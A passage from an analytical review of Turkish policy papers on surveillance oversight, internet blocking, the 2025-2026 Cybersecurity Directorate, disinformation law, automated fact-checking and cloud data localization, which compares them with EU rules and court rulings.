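Under that ruling, much depends on the quality of supervision, which is Ünver's subject. He barely mentions Turkey in his paper, but his explanation applies to it.

Ünver borrows the idea of a secrecy cost from the political scientist Michael Colaresi. Keeping a secret requires encryption, secure storage and trusted staff. Disclosure has a transparency cost, because rivals also learn whatever a government tells its citizens, and the government must then spend more to regain its advantage. Democracies face both costs, since voters and parliaments can demand information and punish abuse. Authoritarian governments avoid much of the transparency cost, but they also lose the criticism that would have exposed their mistakes. Ünver has no way to measure these costs, so he describes the trade-off without showing where the balance should be.

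Ergun borrows the term "surveillance-industrial complex" from earlier scholars to describe the relationship between security agencies and technology companies. He considers it more one-sided than the military-industrial complex. Companies collect the data and pay for the infrastructure, the state compels them to hand the data over, and the companies take most of the blame when the public finds out. This describes Facebook or a telephone operator fairly well, but not firms that sell surveillance tools, which profit from the state's demand. Ergun cites reports that Turkish agencies and companies used spyware from two such firms, Hacking Team and Gamma International.

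Oversight falls behind because agencies adopt new tools before any law covers them, and legislators often lack the technical knowledge to ask the right questions. Governments also resist checks that slow urgent decisions, especially while foreign agencies expand their own capabilities. In France, the reviewing commission learned of a decision to collect data in bulk only after the prime minister had made it. Britain requires approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner, but Ünver doubts that the commissioner has enough time for a proper review.

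He prefers committees like those of Sweden and Canada, where technical experts sit with legislators, and he supports Colaresi's proposal that governments disclose secrets after a reasonable delay. He adds that oversight works only where elections are truly competitive, a serious condition that also applies to Ergun's parliamentary body. The paper has some careless errors, such as calling Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, a vice president of the United States.

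### Oversight and rights in 2025 and 2026

Parliament tightened Law No. 5651 for social media platforms in 2020 and made spreading disinformation a crime in 2022. Blocking and cyber security came under new management when Erdoğan created the Cybersecurity Directorate by decree on 8 January 2025 and placed it directly under the presidency. A cybersecurity law that March gave the Directorate access to data and records held by public bodies and companies, set up a Cybersecurity Board under the president, and introduced prison terms of two to five years for knowingly spreading false claims of a data leak. In an episode similar to those in Ergun's table, police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on the day the law took effect, and users in the city lost normal access to X, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok.

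The Directorate began as a body for strategy and policy, as Samanyolu Haber notes in *Sosyal medyaya yeni sansür mekanizması* (2026). In July 2026 parliament gave it BTK's powers over domain names and under Law No. 5651, according to Küstür's *BTK'nın internet yetkileri SGB'ye geçti* (2026). BTK also had to hand over the related data centres and equipment within three months, as OGÜN Haber reported in *TBMM'den siber güvenlik düzenlemesi* (2026).

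The government has a reasonable case for a strong central agency, because attacks spread quickly between sectors and the state had divided responsibility among several bodies. According to the statement carried by Sputnik Türkiye's *Siber Güvenlik Kurulu toplandı* (2026), the Board discussed in October how artificial intelligence is changing the scale and speed of cyber threats, and how influence campaigns on digital platforms affect national security. It also received a Digital Sovereignty Strategy meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Siber Güvenlik Başkanı Önal*, the Directorate's head, Ümit Önal, argues that the strong states of the future will be those that control their own technology and can withstand crises.

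Much of the work is protective. Çağlar (2026) reports in *Güvenlik binlerce uzmanla sağlanıyor* that Turkish response teams detected over 101,000 malicious links in a year. In October 2026 the Directorate scanned the country for critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and urged organisations to install updates, according to Karakuş (2026) in *Siber Güvenlik Başkanlığından kritik açıklara karşı ulusal tarama*. Turkey has also followed one of Ergun's suggestions by giving cyber security training to over 837,000 people through BTK's online academy (Çağlar, 2026). Haberler's *BTK geçen yıl en çok erişim engeli kararını kumar ve müstehcenliğe karşı* (2026) reports that gambling, illegal betting, obscenity, prostitution and child abuse accounted for about 99% of BTK's blocking decisions in a single year.

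Critics object mainly to the powers over content and traffic. Samanyolu Haber's *Muhalef uyumaya devam ederken Saray’a bağlı ‘dijital’ karakol yetkisi verildi!* (2026) describes an article of the law that lets the Directorate order "preventive measures" without a court decision, either at the security services' request or on its own initiative. Providers have two hours to comply, a deadline that dates from the emergency decree of 2016. The measures can include throttling, blocking protocols such as those VPNs use, and shutting down servers, and critics complain that the law does not define their limits. The outlet is fiercely hostile to the government and has links to the Gülen movement, so its language needs discounting. But if the limits are indeed undefined, the article would have difficulty meeting the first part of the ECtHR's test, as the old law did in Yıldırım's case.

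The 99% figure does not resolve this objection, because the share of decisions is a poor measure of their effect on public debate. A single decision can close an encyclopedia or silence a newspaper. In September 2026 the left-wing news site soL Haber (2026) reported that the Directorate had ordered its X account closed. Courts also continue to order very broad blocks. In June one blocked all of the petition platform Change.org, according to DonanımHaber's *Change.org'a Türkiye'den erişim engeli getirildi*. Such blocks are hard to reconcile with the ECtHR's rulings on Google Sites and YouTube.

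Turkey's Constitutional Court has done more than parliament to advance Deniz's recommendations. It ruled in 2019 that the Wikipedia block violated freedom of expression, and it later annulled Article 9 of Law No. 5651, which had let judges block content that harmed someone's personal rights. These rulings show that domestic courts can still apply European standards, though Wikipedia waited more than two and a half years for a remedy.

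Turkey has moved away from the independent oversight Ergun proposed. BTK was at least formally an autonomous regulator. The Directorate answers to the president, who also chairs the Board and appointed the Directorate's two new deputy heads, as Habertürk's *Siber Güvenlik Başkanlığı'na üst düzey atamalar* (2026) reported. Placing a cyber security agency within the executive is not unusual, and France's answers to the prime minister. Putting all blocking powers in one place is not necessarily wrong either. Deniz notes that a judge in the Yıldırım case recommended it because a single authority is easier to monitor. But that advantage depends on somebody doing the monitoring, and nothing in the reported changes gives opposition parties or outside experts that role.

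## Disinformation, platforms, AI and cloud policy, 2018 to 2026

Ünver's third report of 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism and the Future of Political Systems*, was a forecast. According to the summary published by Oxford, where he was a visiting fellow, he argued that automation increasingly drives elections, political decisions and citizenship. His examples were targeted political advertising, facial recognition, automated interactions that deepen polarization, and online polls that automation can easily skew.

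The forecast has been most accurate on facial recognition. Russian police have used cameras in the Moscow metro to detain protesters, and in March 2025 Hungary, an EU member, authorised the use of facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Targeted advertising has met more resistance. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025 because of new rules. The effect of automated accounts is the hardest to judge. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok, but nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed.

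The link to authoritarianism is also less certain than the title suggests. In an interview with Gultasli, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos argues that AI does not automatically strengthen authoritarian rule, because its false alarms and missed targets can provoke resistance. This is plausible, but Turkey's experience is discouraging. The ByLock prosecutions relied on a crude digital test rather than AI, and their errors provoked no serious resistance at home.

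### What counts as disinformation

EDAM's 2023 disinformation papers form a single argument about who should act against false information, and how. *A Primer on Misinformation, Malinformation and Disinformation* (Balkan and Ülgen, 2023), co-written by EDAM analyst Ekin Balkan, begins that argument by defining terms. It avoids "fake news", which covers everything from honest reporting errors to foreign propaganda and which politicians use to attack the press. It takes its terms from the researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, who classify information by whether it is false and whether someone means to do harm with it.

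| Term | False? | Intended to harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Yes | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | Yes |
| Malinformation | No | Yes |

Someone who invents a story that a dam has burst, hoping to cause a panic, is spreading disinformation. A frightened resident who believes the story and forwards it is spreading misinformation, even though the words are the same and the panic may be just as bad. Publishing the dam engineer's private medical records to discredit him would be malinformation.

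Balkan and Ülgen admit that both tests are hard to apply, because people disagree about what is true, a true statement can mislead, and intent is difficult to define. They keep the distinctions anyway because a government that treats every false statement as a threat would seriously damage free expression.

To show the scale of the problem, Balkan and Ülgen cite a study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral of stories that spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. False stories reached 1,500 people about six times as fast as true ones. The sample contained only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so the figure does not describe news in general. Balkan and Ülgen also misreport one result, writing that robots and humans spread false news at practically the same rate. The study found that bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so the gap between them came from human choices and removing bots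 would not close it.

Turkey also has few institutions trusted enough to settle a dispute over facts. In *The Role of Self Regulation and Regulation in Combating Disinformation*, Balkan and Ülgen (2023) reproduce a 2018 survey in which 70% of respondents, including half of the governing party's supporters, called the Turkish media biased and untrustworthy.

### How automated fact-checking works and fails

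EDMO's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Verification* (2025) divides automated fact-checking into three steps: identifying a claim, gathering evidence and reaching a verdict. Ünver's *Emerging Technologies and Automated Fact-Checking* (2023) describes the techniques for each. In a made-up example of how the steps fit together, a minister says in a speech that Turkey is a great country and that annual inflation was 44% in December 2024.

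The software first has to pick out the second statement. ClaimBuster, an early system, was trained on hand-labelled sentences and looks for features such as numbers and names, so it would skip the remark about greatness. The software then searches for evidence in databases, official statistics and earlier fact-checks. The Argentine organisation Chequeado, for example, compares live speeches with its own archive. Finally, a model estimates whether the sources support or contradict the claim. Some systems give more weight to sources with a good record.

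A fact-checking program would mark the minister's claim true if its designers relied on Turkey's statistical institute, which put inflation at 44%, and false if they relied on ENAG, a group of independent economists that put it at 83%. Ünver describes a tool that checks reports against government statements and verified news outlets. This could work well where such sources are independent, but in Turkey it might just repeat the government's position.

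Automated fact-checking also has technical limits. Most models need labelled examples, which are scarce in many languages, and Ünver warns that a model that does well in English may do badly in other languages. A thesis from Ankara's Middle East Technical University, *Multilingual, Multimodal and Explainable Approaches for Automated Fact-Checking Problem*, adds that it is hard to see how the models reach their verdicts, and that false posts often mix text, images and speech. Chatbots that search the web can now carry out all three steps in one answer. This removes much of the engineering Ünver describes, but the sources still have to be chosen.

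Ünver concludes that human judgement remains indispensable, and his account of the techniques is mostly standard. However, he refers to Indian general elections in 2023, EU elections in 2022 and a Tokyo Olympics in 2022, none of which took place. He also says University of Tokyo researchers deployed an AI tool after a devastating Tokyo earthquake in 2023. There was no such earthquake, and the news story he cites is about rumours after a 2021 earthquake off north-eastern Japan. None of these cases is evidence that the technology works.

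*Combating Disinformation* (Balkan and Ünver, 2023), the policy paper that completes the series, has the same problem. It describes a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI, that caused a scandal for a Malaysian opposition figure in 2021 before forensic analysis exposed it, but it gives no source. The nearest known case dates from 2019 and involved a government minister, and analysts found no proof that the video was manipulated. That case illustrates a different danger, which is that politicians can dismiss embarrassing recordings as deepfakes.

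### What platforms should do and what the law should do

The paper on regulation, which EDAM also published in Turkish as *Dezenformasyonla Mücadelede Özdenetim ve Düzenlemenin Rolü* (2023), starts by describing what platforms do voluntarily. Facebook labels posts that fact-checkers have rated and shows misleading ones to fewer people. Google ranks reputable sources higher and stops some publishers of falsehoods from earning advertising money. TikTok encourages users to make videos responding to false ones.

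These efforts have been patchy. Balkan and Ülgen cite research which found that Twitter neither removed nor labelled up to 59% of the content that fact-checkers had rated false, compared with 20% to 30% for YouTube and Facebook. Fact-checking is also slow, so a label may arrive after most people have seen the post. Platforms can also easily withdraw voluntary promises. Twitter left the EU's code on disinformation in May 2023, and Meta ended its partnership with fact-checkers in the United States in January 2025.

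Balkan and Ülgen therefore favour what they call co-regulation. Platforms would still decide what to do about individual posts, but the law would require them to explain their methods, admit outside auditors and share data with researchers. Their model is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and does not make disinformation illegal as such. *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation* describes the EU's approach similarly, as a combination of procedural safeguards, risk regulation and co-regulation.

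In July 2020 Turkey's parliament amended Law No. 5651 to cover foreign platforms with more than a million daily users in the country. These platforms had to appoint a local representative, answer individuals' removal requests within 48 hours, store Turkish users' data in Turkey and publish a report every six months. In October 2022 a second law made it a crime to spread false information publicly in order to cause fear or panic.

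| | EDAM's 2023 proposals | Digital Services Act | Turkey's laws of 2020 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who spread falsehoods | No criminal penalties | No penalties for users | One to three years in prison |
| Main duties of platforms | Transparency, cooperation with researchers and fact-checkers | Risk assessment, audits, labelled ads, data for researchers | Local representative, fast replies, local data storage, reports |
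| Heaviest sanctions on platforms | No figure, but a right of appeal | Fines of up to 6% of global turnover, temporary suspension by a court | Fines, an advertising ban, bandwidth cuts of up to 90% |
| Appeals | Accessible, with a fixed deadline | Complaints to the platform, outside dispute bodies, courts | Courts whose independence EDAM doubts |

The Turkish government defended the 2020 law by pointing to Germany's NetzDG, a 2017 law that fined platforms for leaving up illegal content. The two laws share some provisions, but Balkan and Ülgen reply that the German law did not let the state block a platform. Turkish courts are also less independent, so the same wording can have harsher results.

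The sanctions had an effect on Twitter, which agreed in March 2021 to set up a local office, two months after Turkey banned advertising on the platform. The company had earlier refused most Turkish removal requests, but just before the May 2023 elections it restricted some content in Turkey. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the year before, said Turkey would otherwise have throttled the whole service. In March 2025 the company, by then called X, publicly objected to orders against more than 700 accounts, though it had already withheld some accounts in Turkey.

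Balkan and Ünver want clear legal definitions, cooperation between the state, platforms and researchers instead of criminal charges against individuals, and appeals that finish within a set time. Clear definitions would probably achieve the least. The text of the 2022 law already requires a false statement and a motive to cause fear, which is close to the definition in EDAM's own primer. Sinan Aygül, the first journalist sentenced under the law, still received ten months in February 2023 over a post about alleged sexual abuse that he had already retracted with an apology. By EDAM's definitions, this looks more like misinformation than disinformation. Yet prosecutors did not charge Erdoğan after he showed rally crowds a doctored video in May 2023 that linked his election opponent to the PKK.

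Dropping criminal penalties would do more, because it would not depend on the good faith of prosecutors. Co-regulation would be harder to adopt in Turkey. The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, and courts outside its control can overturn its decisions. If Turkey copied the DSA, it would have to give a public body the power to fine and suspend platforms, and the obvious candidates answer to the president. Balkan and Ülgen recognise that regulation is riskier where courts and regulators are weak, but they do not say which Turkish body should hold these powers.

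### The transatlantic dispute over digital rules

The European model has also become riskier to copy. Ülgen and EDAM researcher Alina İltutmuş (2025) describe in *Transatlantik Ticaret Geriliminin Merkezinde* how the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the market power of the largest technology companies, became part of the trade dispute between Washington and Brussels. The July 2025 paper names no research programme and does not appear on EDAM's English list of cyber papers.

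In February 2025 Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose rules hold back American companies. Two months later the Commission imposed the first fines under the DMA, €500 million on Apple for the design of its App Store and €200 million on Meta for making users accept tracking or pay. The White House called the fines economic extortion. The DMA was due for review in 2026, and Ülgen and İltutmuş thought the Commission would have to choose between easing the pressure on these companies and extending the rules to new areas such as AI. They suggested it might try to avoid that choice through consultation, guidance and formal commitments from companies.

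They also noted that X had escaped a fine, which had led to speculation that Musk's closeness to Trump was influencing enforcement. That has changed. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly over its paid blue check marks. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the law, from entering the country. (The paper wrongly places X among the companies suspected of breaching the DMA, though the proceedings it describes fall under the DSA.)

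Most important for Turkey, Ülgen and İltutmuş warn that countries that align their rules with Brussels could also become targets for Washington. Turkey was working on a law similar to the DMA in 2023, and much of EDAM's advice is to move closer to European standards. That advice may still be right, but it now carries a risk that EDAM did not have to consider in its 2023 papers.

### Which data should stay in Turkey

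According to the published summary of EDAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Middle Powers* (2024), the United States and China have the resources to shape their own future in AI, and small states such as Singapore can adapt quickly, but middle powers have to balance sovereignty against globalization and personal liberties against regulation at the same time. The summary does not propose a policy for doing this. Akkaya and Ülgen propose one for cloud computing, which means renting storage and computing power from a provider's data centres.

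EDAM had been writing about this for a decade. In June 2016 Ünver and Kim noted that PayPal had cited incompatible regulatory requirements when it withdrew from Turkey. The company had objected to a demand to move its IT systems into the country.

Data localization laws require certain data to be stored or processed inside the country. Akkaya and Ülgen distinguish localization from data sovereignty, which depends on whose laws apply to the data, the company that runs the system, its staff and the encryption keys. Storing data in Turkey therefore does not guarantee sovereignty. Amazon's cloud business has opened a site in Istanbul where companies subject to localization rules can keep their data while connecting to its larger centre in Frankfurt, according to Daily Sabah's *Big Tech Bets on Türkiye as Cloud Investments Accelerate*. But under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities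 can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data are abroad. Akkaya and Ülgen call this problem "false sovereignty" and rate it among the most likely and most damaging results of a broad localization law.

They propose strict localization for a few critical systems and would let most personal and commercial data go abroad under certain conditions. They would also use better permits, energy supplies and incentives to attract data centres, so that many companies store data in Turkey without being legally required to. For sensitive government work they want a sovereign cloud, a service designed to limit foreign control. Foreign companies could take part if the customer or a local body held the encryption keys, Turkish authorities vetted the staff with privileged access, and independent auditors checked the system.

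Akkaya and Ülgen list ten categories of data but do not say which must stay. Their criteria give a fairly clear answer for two of their examples, a birth registry and a retailer's customer database.

- **The birth registry** would stay. The state cannot issue identity documents or run elections without it, and a foreign government or company should not be able to cut off access. The main copy could sit in Ankara, which the authors prefer for government systems, with a backup in another region in case of an earthquake.
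- **The customer database** could go to Frankfurt. The retailer would need a legal basis, a suitable contract, encryption, records of who had access and a risk assessment. If the service failed, the retailer would suffer, but the state would keep working.

A hospital's archive of scans is harder to classify. The data are sensitive, but the hospital may want to use a foreign diagnostic service that is better or cheaper than any available in Turkey. The proposal's effect depends on how cases like this are classified, and a ministry could turn selective localization into broad localization by calling more categories critical. Akkaya and Ülgen want Turkey to publish binding classifications within 12 months, which would at least make that expansion visible.

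Their case against broad localization rests partly on cost. They cite a 2025 estimate by the OECD and the World Trade Organization that removing existing localization measures would raise GDP by 0.18% and exports by 0.26% on average. At the $9 million to $10 million per megawatt they quote for Turkey, a planned 48-megawatt centre in Ankara would cost roughly $430 million to $480 million to build. But the GDP estimate is an international average, not a figure for Turkey, and a government worried about a foreign power switching off its systems might accept losing 0.18% of GDP to prevent it. The stronger argument is that broad localization would not prevent it, because foreign companies could still control the systems.

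A sovereign cloud does not fully solve this either. If the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. But most services have to decrypt data to work with it, and a foreign provider can still stop updates or withdraw. This matters in practice for the Turkish state, whose cloud strategy is to buy as much of its IT infrastructure as possible from commercial providers, according to Digital Watch's *Türkiye’s Public Cloud Computing Strategy*.

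### Protecting data from the Turkish state

The most serious objection to localization is that data in Turkey are easier for Turkish authorities to seize. The Cybersecurity Directorate already has access to companies' records. Akkaya and Ülgen accept that localization can give the state unchecked access to data, and they ask for court approval, tests of necessity and proportionality, transparency reports and independent audits. These safeguards are sensible, but EDAM's authors requested much the same ones in 2018 without success. Akkaya and Ülgen still rate the risk to rights as only "medium" in likelihood and would have the Directorate help lead on security standards.

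The state already holds the birth registry, so keeping it in Turkey gives the government no new information about anyone. The danger to privacy comes from localizing data that private companies hold, such as bank records, phone records and private messages. If Turkey limited strict localization to the state's own systems, it would gain most of the protection against foreign pressure with little loss of privacy.

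The 2020 amendment to Law No. 5651 requires social media platforms to store their Turkish users' data in Turkey. Akkaya and Ülgen do not discuss this rule in their review of Turkish law, although it covers millions of people and fails their own test, since no critical state function depends on where Instagram stores users' messages.
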